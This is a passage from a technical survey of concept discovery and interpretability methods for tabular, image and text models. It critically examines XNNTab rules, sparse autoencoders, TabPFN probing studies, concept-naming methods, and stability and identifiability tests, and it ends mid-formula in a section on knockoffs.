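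An earlier workshop paper, *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025), lists the rules for the Churn data with counts that can be used to recalculate precision. For one feature, the rule "three or more products" covers 196 strongly activating rows. For another feature, the same rule with an added limit on the account balance covers 215 such rows. Adding a condition cannot increase the number of rows that meet a rule, so at least 215 rows have three or more products. If both counts come from the same training rows, at least 19 rows meet the first rule without strongly activating its feature, and the rule's precision is at most 91%.

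### Reading the Adult rules

The main paper prints 15 rules for Adult, and the workshop paper gives the full list of 33. The 15 are the same in both papers, although the workshop version used a fixed cut-off of 0.75, a value the later search never tries. The printed rules therefore probably come from the older procedure. The table shows ten of the 33, with age and hours rounded down to whole numbers:

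| Feature | Strongly activating rows | Rule | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15,294 | Not married, education-num below 13, capital gain at most 8,028 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 11,968 | Not married, age at most 37, education-num below 12 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 11,634 | Not married, age at most 34, education-num below 12 | 0.56 |
| 54 | 10,889 | Not married, age at most 31, education-num below 13 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 1,758 | Age at most 20, at most 24 hours a week | 0.43 |
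| 63 | 978 | Female, age at most 18, at most 24 hours a week | 0.24 |
| 22 | 225 | Capital gain above 26,532, not in farming or fishing, more than 18 hours a week | 0.82 |
| 18 | 226 | Capital gain above 26,532, relationship not "other relative" | 0.82 |
| 61 | 480 | Capital gain above 70,654.5 | 0.32 |
| 36 | 152 | Capital gain above 70,654.5 | 1.00 |

Features 61 and 36 appear only in the full list. In the main paper's selection, recall runs from 0.24 to 0.82.

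Several rules are near-duplicates. Everyone who meets the rule for feature 8 also meets the one for feature 9, and the full list contains eight variations on "unmarried, young and less schooled". The unmarried 23-year-old from the earlier example meets ten of the 33 rules, which a reader could mistake for ten separate reasons to predict a low income.

The rules for very large capital gains overlap even more, with thirteen of them covering the same 152 or 153 rows. The highest capital gain in the Adult file is 99,999 and the next highest is 41,310, so a limit of 70,654.5 picks out only the people with the top value. Ten of the thirteen rules have perfect recall. The main paper's selection leaves out all ten, so it makes the rules look less accurate than they are on average, but also less repetitive. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that several rules are redundant and suggest pruning them.

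Some conditions exclude almost no rows. The rules for features 18 and 22 cover 185 and 183 rows, and both include a large capital gain. The conditions about farming and "other relative" are probably there to remove a few exceptions and reach perfect precision. These rules are not evidence that the network treats farmers differently, though a reader could easily take them that way.

The most serious problem with the list is that most of the features active in a typical decision have no rule that the person meets. The rows covered by the 33 rules add up to about 65,000, or roughly two rules per training row, while an average of 29 features are active. Every rule requires a person to be unmarried, to be 20 or younger, or to have a capital gain above 14,682. A married 45-year-old with no capital gain therefore meets none of them, even though at least 23 features are active in every Adult decision.

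Rules can also expose shortcuts. One rule for Spambase describes emails in which "hp" is common while exclamation marks and the word "receive" are rare. Staff at Hewlett-Packard assembled the dataset, so the feature may recognise the collectors' own mail rather than legitimate email in general. A heat map over the columns could have drawn attention to "hp", but the rule also shows the direction of the effect and the words that go with it.

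### Does each feature have one meaning?

Elhadri and colleagues assume that an SAE will separate a tabular network's mixed activations into recognisable features. They take this assumption from research on language models, where SAEs often do so, and do not test it on tables. *Position* (2025), which recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. A rule with a recall of 0.24 cannot show that a feature meets this definition.

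Features 61 and 36 have the same rule, but feature 36 responds strongly only to the 152 people the rule describes, while feature 61 also responds strongly to 328 others. Those 328 people might have something in common that a short rule cannot express, such as a particular ratio of two columns, or they might belong to a second, unrelated concept. Skope-rules can return several rules that cover different parts of a set, but XNNTab keeps only one, so it would miss a second concept. Running Skope-rules again on the rows that the first rule misses would be a simple way to look for one.

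### What a sum of rules explains

The model adds up feature strengths, and the rules are descriptions attached to those strengths afterwards. Suppose feature 5 has a weight of −2 for "high income". Three people, with invented strengths, could then get these contributions:

| Person | Meets the rule for feature 5 | Strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 19, 20 hours a week | Yes | 1.5 | −3.0 |
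| Age 20, 24 hours a week | Yes | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| Age 22, 20 hours a week | No | 0.9 | −1.8 |

The weights and strengths show exactly how much the feature lowers each score. They don't explain why the first person's strength is nearly twice the second's, because the strength comes from the hidden layers, which are still opaque. The rule doesn't account for the third person, who does not meet it but has a larger contribution than the second.

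A rule also doesn't show which columns the network used. Skope-rules learns from the rows alone, so "not married" could appear in a rule because the network responds to the relationship column, which contains much the same information. Changing one column at a time and recording the feature's strength would help to separate the effects of the two columns, although some altered rows would be unrealistic.

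Even a perfect set of rules could be too long to use. The rules themselves are short, but the number of active features varies widely:

| Dataset | Features learned | Average active per decision | Average conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 64 | 28.7 | 2.18 |
| Churn | 64 | 33 | 1.8 |
| Credit | 57 | 19 | 2.9 |
| Spambase | 10 | 3.3 | 3 |
| Covertype | 175 | 115 | 2.2 |
| Gesture | 64 | 32 | 2.8 |
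| Car | 88 | 27 | 2.2 |

A Spambase explanation with three or four features is manageable. On Covertype, two thirds of the features are active in an average decision, which is not sparse. Elhadri and colleagues call XNNTab "fully interpretable", but they acknowledge that the rules are post hoc and incomplete, and that many active features make a prediction harder to interpret.

### Networks trained once for many tables

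XNNTab trains a new network for each dataset. Developers train a tabular foundation model once, usually on millions of artificial tables, and other people then apply it to new tables. The user supplies some labelled rows and the rows to predict, and the network fills in the missing labels without changing its weights. TabPFN is the most studied example.

This makes concepts harder to identify, because a row's activations depend on the labelled table that accompanies it. Gupta and colleagues encountered this problem when they probed TabPFN for the coefficients α and β in tables generated by z = αx + βy. When they gave TabPFN each table separately and pooled the activations, the probe failed even on its own training data. It succeeded when they combined the tables into one and added a column that identified each pair of coefficients. They suspect that this probe identified which pair a row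 belonged to rather than decoding the coefficients.

#### What probes can read

Gupta and colleagues also used tables generated by z = a × b + c. A linear probe could recover the product a × b from the middle layers, starting around layer 6, which they interpret as evidence that TabPFN calculates the product before adding c. But their probes could also recover c, as well as the final answer z from layer 5. Since a × b = z − c, a linear probe can obtain the product by subtraction, whether or not the network calculates it separately.

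The answer was readable at layer 5, but TabPFN's own output step produced it only at around layer 8. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) found a similar gap in six tabular foundation models tested on 49 yes-or-no prediction tasks. Output steps trained separately for each layer performed well early in the network, while the original output step improved suddenly at a later layer. Information can therefore be present in a layer before the rest of the model can use it in that form.

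*Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) describes a decoder trained to read a graph of causes and effects from TabPFN's activations, and reports that this information is concentrated in the middle layers. Although the graph is causal, the evidence is correlational, as with any other probe, because nobody changed the activations to see how TabPFN's predictions would change.

#### Neurons that match diagnosis codes

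Knauer and Rodner's *In Search of Grandmother Cells* compares TabPFN's neurons with diagnosis codes that were not among the network's inputs. The title refers to the idea of a brain cell that responds to only one thing, such as a person's grandmother. For each code, Knauer and Rodner ranked all the neurons by how much information their activations carried about that code. A neuron's selectivity for a code is its ranking score for that code divided by the sum of its scores for all codes.

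The highest selectivity was 0.73, so no neuron responded to one diagnosis alone. The best matches were statistically significant in two of the four prediction tasks. One of these was predicting hospitalisation, where a neuron in layer 8 matched transport accidents. The scores depend on rank, so a neuron can score highly for a code just because the other neurons are even less informative about it.

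In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) repeated the search with a direct measure of information instead of the ranks. They also left out rare diagnoses, used a newer version of TabPFN, and tested for chance matches by shuffling the codes between patients. Fewer than 1% of the neurons were significantly associated with specific codes. Transport accidents were no longer among the top matches, which now included depression, heart failure and obesity. They changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change removed the earlier result, but it would be unwise to treat any single neuron as TabPFN's concept of a diagnosis.

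#### Changing the network to test what it uses

Causal tests intervene on the network and measure how the prediction changes. Most such tests on tabular foundation models concern attention, which these networks use to combine information from different rows or columns. Attention gives each row or column a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson et al., 2026) reports that version 2 of TabPFN behaves as if it takes a weighted vote over its labelled rows. For example, if a new row gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three rows labelled high, low and high income, the vote for high income is 0.8. Across 49 datasets, votes calculated from the weights in layer 9 had an average correlation of 0.89 with TabPFN's own probabilities. Making all the weights in that layer equal reduced accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49, about the same as always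 guessing the most common class. This drop shows that the network needs these weights, which the correlation alone could not show.

TabICLv2, another tabular foundation model, is about as accurate but works differently. Biloš and colleagues averaged its final activations for each class and assigned each new row to the class with the nearest average. This gave an accuracy of 0.854, compared with 0.864 for the model itself and 0.470 for a vote. An explanation method that suits one of these models may therefore fail on the other. For TabPFN, a list of the labelled rows with the most weight might explain a prediction better than a list of concepts.

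In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, a separate team, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), studied the attention between columns in TabPFN-2.5. Each layer has three attention heads, which calculate their weights independently. The researchers switched off one head at a time on two artificial tasks. On one of them, z = a × b + c, switching off one head in the first layer had about five times the effect of switching off any other. Another head in that layer focused just as narrowly on a few columns, but removing it made almost no difference, so a component can look specialised without being needed.

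On the second task, which used 50 columns, the same head mattered most near the end of the network, so its role is not fixed. The team also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the output. A direction calculated from one set of rows had almost no effect on other rows. They suggest that TabPFN stores information about a task in the attention weights, which depend on the table, and has no stable direction for it. If that is right, CAVs and SAEs may work poorly on TabPFN, because both describe concepts as directions.

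Changing the attention itself has had some success. Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026), in *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, increased the weight TabPFN gave to columns that a causal graph linked to the outcome. On artificial data that changed between training and testing, this raised the AUC slightly, by 0.011. A random graph produced no gain, which shows that the choice of columns mattered. Because the researchers supplied the graph, the result does not show that TabPFN had already represented it.

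All these studies of TabPFN used version 2 or 2.5. Their findings about particular layers and heads may not apply to the successor, *TabPFN-3*, whose technical report appeared in May 2026.

#### Discovery in a pretrained model

The causal tests of TabPFN, like the probes and neuron comparisons, started from something the researchers had chosen, so they did not discover concepts. *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to discovery, using a different model that was pretrained to predict hidden laboratory results from a patient's other results. The model summarises each patient's results in 768 numbers, and an SAE trained on these summaries found 627 features without using any labels.

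A language model then compared patients whose data activated each feature with patients whose data did not, and described the feature. Holland and colleagues also tested whether the features predicted 141 diseases one to four years later. For the laboratory features, 1,354 of 88,407 feature–disease pairs passed a strict significance test. They ran the same analysis on features from scans and radiology reports. Of all the significant associations, 69% were replicated in other patients at the same hospital and 74% at a second hospital.

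These results show that many features carry stable information about patients' health, but not that any prediction model relies on them. For instance, one laboratory feature that the language model linked to blocked bile flow was associated with later liver cancer. A doctor could investigate that association even if no model used the feature. To explain a model's prediction, an analyst would still have to change the feature and measure the effect on the output.

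Holland and colleagues tested the assumption of one meaning per feature more directly than the XNNTab papers did, and it did not always hold. Some features needed a description that combined several distinct medical findings. The pretrained model may have mixed these findings together, or the SAE may have failed to separate them. The findings may also usually occur in the same patients, much as being young and being unmarried go together in the Adult data. In that case, a larger SAE trained on the same patients would have little information for telling them apart.

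## Naming a discovered concept

Most discovery methods return something without a name, such as a cluster of image pieces, a direction in activation space or a mask over columns. A name is a claim about how the concept behaves on every input, although people and programs usually choose it after looking at only a few. If an analyst names a feature "student", for example, students should activate it and other people should not. The four common ways of naming differ in cost and in the mistakes they tend to produce:

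| Who or what names the concept | Procedure | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Look at the inputs that activate it most and choose a word | Paid time for every concept | A name for whatever stands out in those inputs |
| Image–text model | Score how well candidate words match the images | A list of words and many passes through the model | The best word on the list, even if none fits |
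| Language model | Summarise the top examples | Several queries per concept | A plausible story from general knowledge |
| Rule learner | Search for column limits that pick out the activating rows | A little computing time | A description of only some of those rows |

### People and top examples

Having people name concepts is cheap when the task doesn't require experts such as radiologists or fraud analysts, who cost far more. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) paid online workers $10.50 an hour to judge concepts found in text. At that rate, having three people spend two minutes each on a concept would cost about a dollar.

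People often disagree about what to name a concept, as they did in ACE's naming study. More discussion may not help, because several names can fit the top examples equally well. If the ten rows that activate a feature most all describe 19-year-olds with part-time jobs, "student", "teenager" and "part-timer" are all reasonable. Choosing between them requires rows that fit some of these names but not others.

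### Matching words to images

An image–text model such as CLIP has one encoder for pictures and another for text, trained so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. To name a concept, an analyst can use the model to compare the pictures that activate the concept with a set of candidate words and choose the closest match. This method always returns a word, even if none of the candidates is suitable. A word that fits the pictures may also be the wrong name, because the classifier may be responding to something else in them.

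Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, object that existing methods of this kind name single units of a network without testing whether the named concept affects predictions. Their alternative, language-anchored decomposition (LAD), appeared in July 2026 and starts from the words. It works on one class at a time:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, proposes 25 short phrases for visible attributes, such as "pointy ears" for cats. Filters remove the class name and near-duplicates.
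2. LAD makes 49 copies of each photograph, each with a small red circle at a different position on a 7 × 7 grid. CLIP scores how well each copy matches each phrase.
3. The scores form a table S, with a row for each position and a column for each phrase. LAD keeps S fixed and finds the non-negative directions W that minimise ‖A − SW‖², where A contains the classifier's activations.
4. For a new photograph, LAD keeps the directions fixed and solves for their strengths from the activations, without using CLIP.

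Ordinary NMF learns both tables and leaves someone to name the directions afterwards. In LAD, each direction belongs to a phrase from the start.

Akash and colleagues tested LAD on a ResNet34 with 500 ImageNet classes. They compared it with ICE, CRAFT and FACE, an NMF method that also keeps the network's predictions close to the originals. In both tests below, a higher score is better:

| Method | Adding concepts | Removing concepts |
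|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| LAD with learned scores instead of CLIP's | 0.942 | 0.507 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 |

LAD's removal score falls sharply without CLIP's scores, so those scores change which directions LAD finds. But FACE uses no words and does better than LAD on removal, so words are not essential for finding influential concepts.

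These tests can't show that a name is right. If an analyst swapped the labels "maple neck" and "tuning pegs" on two finished directions for electric guitars, every score would stay the same. A name can also be wrong when two features always appear together. If the list for police vans includes "blue paint" but not "lettering", and the lettering is always on blue paint, LAD could learn a direction for lettering and label it "blue paint". Repeating the fit with phrases written for another class would show how much the choice of words matters.

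The maps sometimes reveal a bad match. On skin-lesion images, phrases such as "irregular shape" mostly highlighted the lesion's border and the surrounding skin, while the diagnostic detail was inside the lesion. The removal score was only 0.418, compared with 0.954 on retinal photographs. On a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head and "cold blooded" highlighted the rock and water around a crocodile. The removal score for this network was 0.02, partly because it predicts from a separate summary that the test leaves unchanged.

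Naming takes up nearly all of LAD's computing time. Fitting the directions for a class takes 0.03 seconds, compared with about 15 seconds to write the phrases and 6.5 to score the images. Processing 1,000 classes would take about six hours on the graphics card Akash and colleagues used.

### Training concepts that a language model can describe

Sun and colleagues use a language model to improve the concepts as well as to name them. Their method, ECO-Concept, trains a text classifier with 20 unlabelled concepts. The concepts compete for each token (a word or part of a word), and the classifier predicts from the total attention that each concept gives to the text. After this initial training, ECO-Concept does the following:

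1. GPT-4o receives the ten texts with the highest attention for a concept, along with the attention values. It summarises the concept in at most ten words or answers that it found no relation.
2. GPT-4o-mini receives the summary and 100 other texts with high attention. It marks each token 1 if it relates to the summary and 0 if it does not.
3. Training continues with a penalty for the squared difference between the marks and the classifier's attention. The penalty is larger for concepts that matter more to the prediction.

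Suppose the summary is "complaints about service", and "waiter" is marked 1 and "delicious" 0. If the concept gives "waiter" an attention of 0.2 and "delicious" 0.7, the squared differences are 0.64 and 0.49, so training tends to raise the attention to "waiter" and lower it for "delicious". When GPT-4o finds no relation, all the marks are 0, which weakens the concept. The process repeats until the summaries stop changing, which took at most three rounds.

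ECO-Concept matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy of an ordinary classifier on all seven datasets. Between 60% and 85% of its concepts had a clear meaning, compared with 35–65% for Cockatiel, which applies NMF to an already trained text classifier. That measure favours ECO-Concept, because its training rewards concepts that a language model can summarise.

The tests with people are more convincing. Participants picked the intruder among four texts 70–90% of the time with ECO-Concept and 63–85% with Cockatiel, compared with 25% expected from guessing. When they predicted the classifier's answers on news articles, they were right 86.7% of the time with ECO-Concept's explanations, 83.3% with Cockatiel's and 70.8% with none. With 20 articles and three answers for each, the gap between the two methods is only two answers out of 60.

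People largely agreed with GPT-4o's summaries, rating them between 4.1 and 4.6 out of 5 on average. But they saw only top examples, and the texts that GPT-4o-mini marked also had high attention. Neither check included texts that fit the summary but do not activate the concept. A concept that responds to complaints about waiters only in reviews that also mention the price could therefore be summarized as "complaints about waiters" and pass both checks.

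Sun and colleagues estimate that training takes about 22% more resources than Cockatiel, and the classifier needs no language-model queries once it is in use. Each round can require marking up to 2,000 texts. The method makes names more accurate by changing the classifier, so it can't name the concepts in a classifier that must stay unchanged.

### Stories from column names

A feature mask gives a language model much less information than a set of examples. In *InterpreTabNet*, Si, Cheng and colleagues (2024) modified TabNet so that each step relies on a few columns and different steps favour different ones. They then asked GPT-4 to interpret the masks. Their prompt described the dataset, named the columns highlighted at each step and included two finished examples from other datasets, but it contained no values from any row.

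For one step on the Adult data, the mask highlighted the columns for race, capital gain and hours per week. GPT-4 described this as "potentially pointing to a relationship between longer working hours and higher income". This is a sensible guess about the world, but the mask doesn't show whether longer hours raise or lower the model's prediction.

GPT-4 also made mistakes about the masks themselves. For a dataset of forest types, it wrote that soil type 34 appears in every step, although the prompt listed it for only three of the four. In the prompt for a poker dataset, the first and fourth steps both highlight column 3, which is identified as the rank of card 2 in the first step, but the names for the fourth step don't include that rank. GPT-4 described both steps fluently without mentioning the contradiction.

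Si and colleagues' checks do little to rule out such stories:

- They asked GPT-4 to interpret masks for artificial data and found no mistakes, but the prompt included the formula that generated the labels.
- They asked GPT-4 to answer as an economist or a physician and got similar interpretations. This shows consistency, which is unsurprising when the column names are the same.
- They asked 20 graduate students to compare GPT-4's descriptions of their masks with its descriptions of the original TabNet's. Twelve preferred the new ones, a result that could easily be chance. The prompt for the original TabNet also told GPT-4 that some of its masks were hard to read.

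Karolczak and Stefanowski warn that language models can write plausible explanations of tabular predictions that have no basis in the predictive model's logic. The explanations can draw on associations from the language model's training text instead of patterns in the data. Column names make this easy, since "age" and "hours per week" could suggest a story about students regardless of what the network had learned. An analyst can check for this by asking the language model to describe randomly chosen columns. If those descriptions are equally convincing, the original one is weak evidence about the predictive model.

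People can also infer too much from a table's columns when they name a concept. Karolczak and Stefanowski call a large, new, central home a "luxury property", although their conditions don't include price or quality.

### Does feature 5 mean "student"?

A rule is harder to misread because its conditions are explicit. For example, Elhadri and colleagues describe XNNTab's feature 5 for the Adult data with the rule "age at most 20.5 and at most 24.5 hours a week".

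The name "student" fits the rule but is a guess, because the rule has no condition about study and Adult has no column for whether someone is enrolled in a course. The rule also covers only 754 (43%) of the 1,758 rows that strongly activate the feature. The people in the other 1,004 rows are older, work longer hours or both.

The name "student" could mislead readers of the explanation. A 20-year-old graduate who works 20 hours a week still meets the rule, but a reader who learns that being a student lowers predicted income may expect the prediction to rise after graduation.

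### Predicting activations on held-out rows

A good name should let someone predict which new rows will activate the feature. Sun and colleagues describe an earlier version of this test for neurons in language models. A model writes an explanation of the neuron from texts that activate it. A model then uses that explanation to predict activations on other texts, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

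For feature 5, the most useful rows are those on which competing names disagree:

| Person | "Student" | "Young part-time worker" |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 19, at college, works 20 hours | Active | Active |
| Aged 19, has left education, works 20 hours | Inactive | Active |
| Aged 30, at college, works 20 hours | Active | Inactive |
| Aged 45, not studying, works 40 hours | Inactive | Inactive |

The first and last people don't help the analyst choose between the two names. The 30-year-old does, because this person fits "student" but should not activate the feature if it responds to young part-time workers. Someone who fits the name but doesn't activate the feature would never appear among the top examples, so the analyst has to look for rows that fit the name without first filtering them by activation.

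The test has four steps:

1. Set aside rows that played no part in training the network, the autoencoder or the rule learner. Use the training rows to fix the cut-off for strong activation.
2. Write each candidate name as a condition on the columns. If that isn't possible, show the name and the rows to people or a language model, but hide the activations.
3. Predict which rows will strongly activate the feature, including rows that fit the name but lie outside the rule.
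4. Compare the predictions with the actual activations.

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 held-out rows, of which 60 strongly activate feature 5, and a separate record of who is enrolled in a course. The results, with invented numbers, might be:

| Name | Rows that fit | Strongly active among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Student" | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| "Young part-time worker" | 35 | 28 | 0.80 | 0.47 |

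Among the 60 active rows, "student" looks slightly better because it fits 30 of them, while "young part-time worker" fits 28. The problem with "student" appears only among the inactive rows, which include 70 students and seven young part-time workers. Overall accuracy would also hide this problem. "Student" is right for 90% of the rows, but predicting that no row activates the feature would be right for 94%.

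Precision also depends on the mix of rows tested. If the analyst tested equal numbers of active and inactive rows, the precision of "student" would rise from 0.30 to about 0.87, because inactive students would be much rarer in the test than in the data. An analyst who adds difficult rows should therefore calculate precision for the original mix.

The Adult data doesn't record enrolment, so an analyst can't run this test for "student" but can run it for "young part-time worker", which needs only the age and hours columns. In this example, that name still leaves more than half of the strong activations unexplained, so an explanation that uses it should show the recall next to it.

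## Testing what a discovered concept means

Suppose an analyst reports that an income model has a concept of young part-time workers. The report combines four claims, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Main test | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is a pattern in the data | Repeat the discovery with new random seeds and new data | The concept disappears, splits or merges with another |
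| The network represents it | Repeat the discovery on an untrained copy of the network | The untrained copy yields the same concept |
| The network uses it | Change the concept while keeping the input realistic | The prediction changes no more than after an unrelated edit |
| It matches a human idea | Have people identify it in new inputs | People disagree, or the name fits inputs that don't activate the concept |

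A concept can pass one test and fail another. For example, young part-time workers are a real group in the Adult data, but a network may not represent that group, or may represent it without using it to make predictions. The table lists the tests in the order an analyst would normally run them. Repeating the discovery comes before realistic edits and studies with people because it takes only computing time, while the others take more work.

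### Repeating the discovery

To check that a concept is a pattern in the data, an analyst repeats the discovery from different random starting points and on different halves of the data. The same feature may be number 5 in one run and number 41 in the next, so the analyst has to match features by their behaviour. One way is to apply the autoencoders from both runs to the same rows and compare which rows strongly activate each feature.

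Suppose feature 5 responds strongly to 1,758 rows, its closest match in the second run responds to 1,600, and 1,400 rows are in both groups. Together the groups contain 1,958 different rows, so the overlap is 1,400/1,958, or 72%. If the closest match shared only 200 rows, the second run would not have found the concept. The second run might also produce one feature for people under 20 and another for people who work short hours. Both patterns would then be in the data, but the first run would have combined them into one concept by chance.

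For a model already in use, the analyst should keep the network fixed and retrain only the autoencoder. Retraining the network too would test whether other networks learn the same concept. A concept could fail that test and still correctly describe the model in use.

Passing a stability test is weaker evidence than failing one. PCA, for example, returns the same directions every time on the same data, even when they mix several ideas. According to Rocchi and colleagues, sparse autoencoders are unstable because many sets of concepts can rebuild the same activations equally well.

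### Two sets of concepts that fit equally well

Suppose a layer has two activations, one for youth and one for short working hours, and the rest of the network computes the high-income score as −2 × youth. Concept set A uses the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its scores are simply the two activations. Set B rotates both directions by about 37°, to (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). For three people, the scores are:

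| Person | Set A: youth, short hours | Set B: first concept, second concept | High-income score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 | 2.2, −0.4 | −4 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 2.0, 1.0 | −2 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0 |

Both sets rebuild the activations exactly. For person 1, set B gives 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6) − 0.4 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (2, 1). Both sets also give the right predictions, because −1.6 × first + 1.2 × second always equals −2 × youth.

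However, the two sets give different explanations. In set A, youth matters and working hours have no effect. In set B, both concepts matter, and person 3's score is zero because contributions of −0.96 and +0.96 cancel out. We cannot tell which set is right from reconstruction error or accuracy, even with more rows of data. Banning negative scores would rule out set B here, but NMF, which has such a ban, can still fit several sets, as happened with "tyre below lettering" in the police van example.

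Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, worked out when a method is certain to find the right set. They assume that a list of true components, z, generated each image, and that the network's activations are e = Dz, where D is an invertible table of numbers. A method with concept directions M identifies the components if

Me = PSz

for every input, where P changes the order of the components and S changes their scale. Each concept score must therefore be one true component, apart from its position in the list and its units. Leemann and colleagues give four sets of conditions that guarantee this:

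| Method | Conditions on the components | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | Their directions in activation space are at right angles |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Independent, with at most one following a normal distribution | None beyond an invertible D |
| Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) | May depend on one another | In any one image, each component affects different pixels |
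| Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) | May depend on one another | The components' effects on the pixels are at right angles, and their relative sizes vary between images |

The condition about normal distributions comes from geometry. If youth and short hours are independent and normally distributed with equal variances, a plot of the rows is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so its shape doesn't show which axes are right. If the rows are instead spread evenly over a square, the right axes are parallel to its sides.

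DMA and IMA use the network's gradients with respect to the pixels. DMA searches for directions whose gradient maps do not overlap, so that one concept responds to a bird's wings and another to its head. Both methods assume that the network does not respond to any change in the image that the components could not have caused. IMA needs its extra condition because of cases like a sky made up of two components. If "left sky" and "right sky" always affect their pixels equally strongly, IMA could just as well return "upper sky" and "lower sky".

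Each of the new methods recovered the components perfectly on artificial images that met its conditions exactly, and failed when the researchers broke those conditions. For a classifier trained on pictures of simple coloured shapes, even the best method was far from full recovery. On a scale where 1 means perfect recovery, ICA scored 0.65 and DMA 0.37 when the components were uncorrelated. When the colours of the floor and background were strongly correlated, DMA scored highest, at 0.44, and ICA scored 0.41.

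These conditions are hard to meet in tabular data. Age, marital status and working hours depend on one another in the Adult data, which rules out the guarantees for PCA and ICA. For DMA, columns would take the place of pixels, so no two concepts could affect the same column in the same row. "Young part-time worker" and "retired" both involve age and would break that rule.

### How the examples shape the explanation

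The same method can explain the same model differently when it uses different data. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained one scene classifier with two collections of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal. The most important concepts for "ice hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For "cornfield", the explanation based on Pascal also included tyres and a dog. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images, which may explain why the results differed.

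CAVs changed just as much. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained two CAVs for each of 32 concepts, one from each collection. The CAVs recognised their concepts well within their own collection, but the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for a concept was only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A description such as "the CAV for box" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the images used to train the CAV. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using data similar to the model's training data.

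They also found that some concepts are harder to learn than the class they are supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, and all five were harder to predict from a standard network's activations than "bathroom" itself. A network is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by first detecting concepts that are harder to detect.

Humans labeled the concepts in these experiments. Concept discovery depends even more on the data, because the concepts themselves come from the data, as well as the examples. An analyst should therefore repeat the discovery on data from another period or place, as well as on random halves of one dataset.

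### Comparing with an untrained network

A pattern can recur in every run because it is in the data, even if the network learned nothing about it. To check for this, an analyst repeats the whole discovery process on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Fel and colleagues ran this check on CRAFT, and it clearly distinguished the trained image classifier from the random one.

The separation between trained and random networks was much less clear in a study of language models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted sparse autoencoders to the Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and to copies with random weights. Another language model described 100 sampled features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether marked words in new texts activated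 the feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, descriptions of features from random networks did about as well as those from trained ones.

As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every word a new random input vector each time it appeared. The descriptions then did little better than guessing. So the features from random networks reflected something real, probably the structure of the text, which random layers can pass on.

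In random networks, features tended to respond to one word or a few, and this didn't change much with depth. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues conclude that average description scores don't measure how abstract a feature is, but they do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. An analyst should therefore compare the two networks' individual concepts as well as their average scores.

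The same test would work for XNNTab. The analyst would fit an autoencoder to an untrained copy of the income network and run the rule learner again. Even with random weights, each unit adds up weighted columns and responds only above a threshold, so some features may pick out young people with short hours by chance. If the untrained copy yields the rule for feature 5 with similar recall, the rule is evidence about the table rather than about what the network learned. The trained network may still use the group, because training can use a pattern that was already easy to read.

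Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and restricted the autoencoder instead. One version could not change its random decoder directions at all, another had to keep each direction within about 37° of its random start, and a third had fixed encoder weights. If ordinary autoencoders score well because they find the model's own features, these versions should do much worse. The actual differences were small:

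| Measure | Restricted autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance rebuilt | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions predict activations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts from single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Each restricted autoencoder still learned something by adjusting the parts that were not fixed. But the results make it hard to treat a score of 0.90 as evidence that the model uses a feature's direction. The useful figure is how far the score exceeds that of a restricted autoencoder trained on the same activations.

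### Limiting chance findings with knockoffs

Large autoencoders offer many opportunities for coincidence. If an analyst tests 32,768 features for a link with some label, using the usual 5% threshold, about 1,600 will pass even if none has a real link. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, deals with this by using knockoffs, a statistical method that limits the expected share of false discoveries. It has four steps:

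1. Give each feature an artificial copy, called a knockoff. The copies have the same pattern of correlations as the real features, but add no information about the label.
2. Train one classifier to predict the label from all the features and copies together.
3. For each feature, calculate W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its copy|.
4. Keep the features with W of at least t, where t is the smallest value that satisfies the condition below.

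(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

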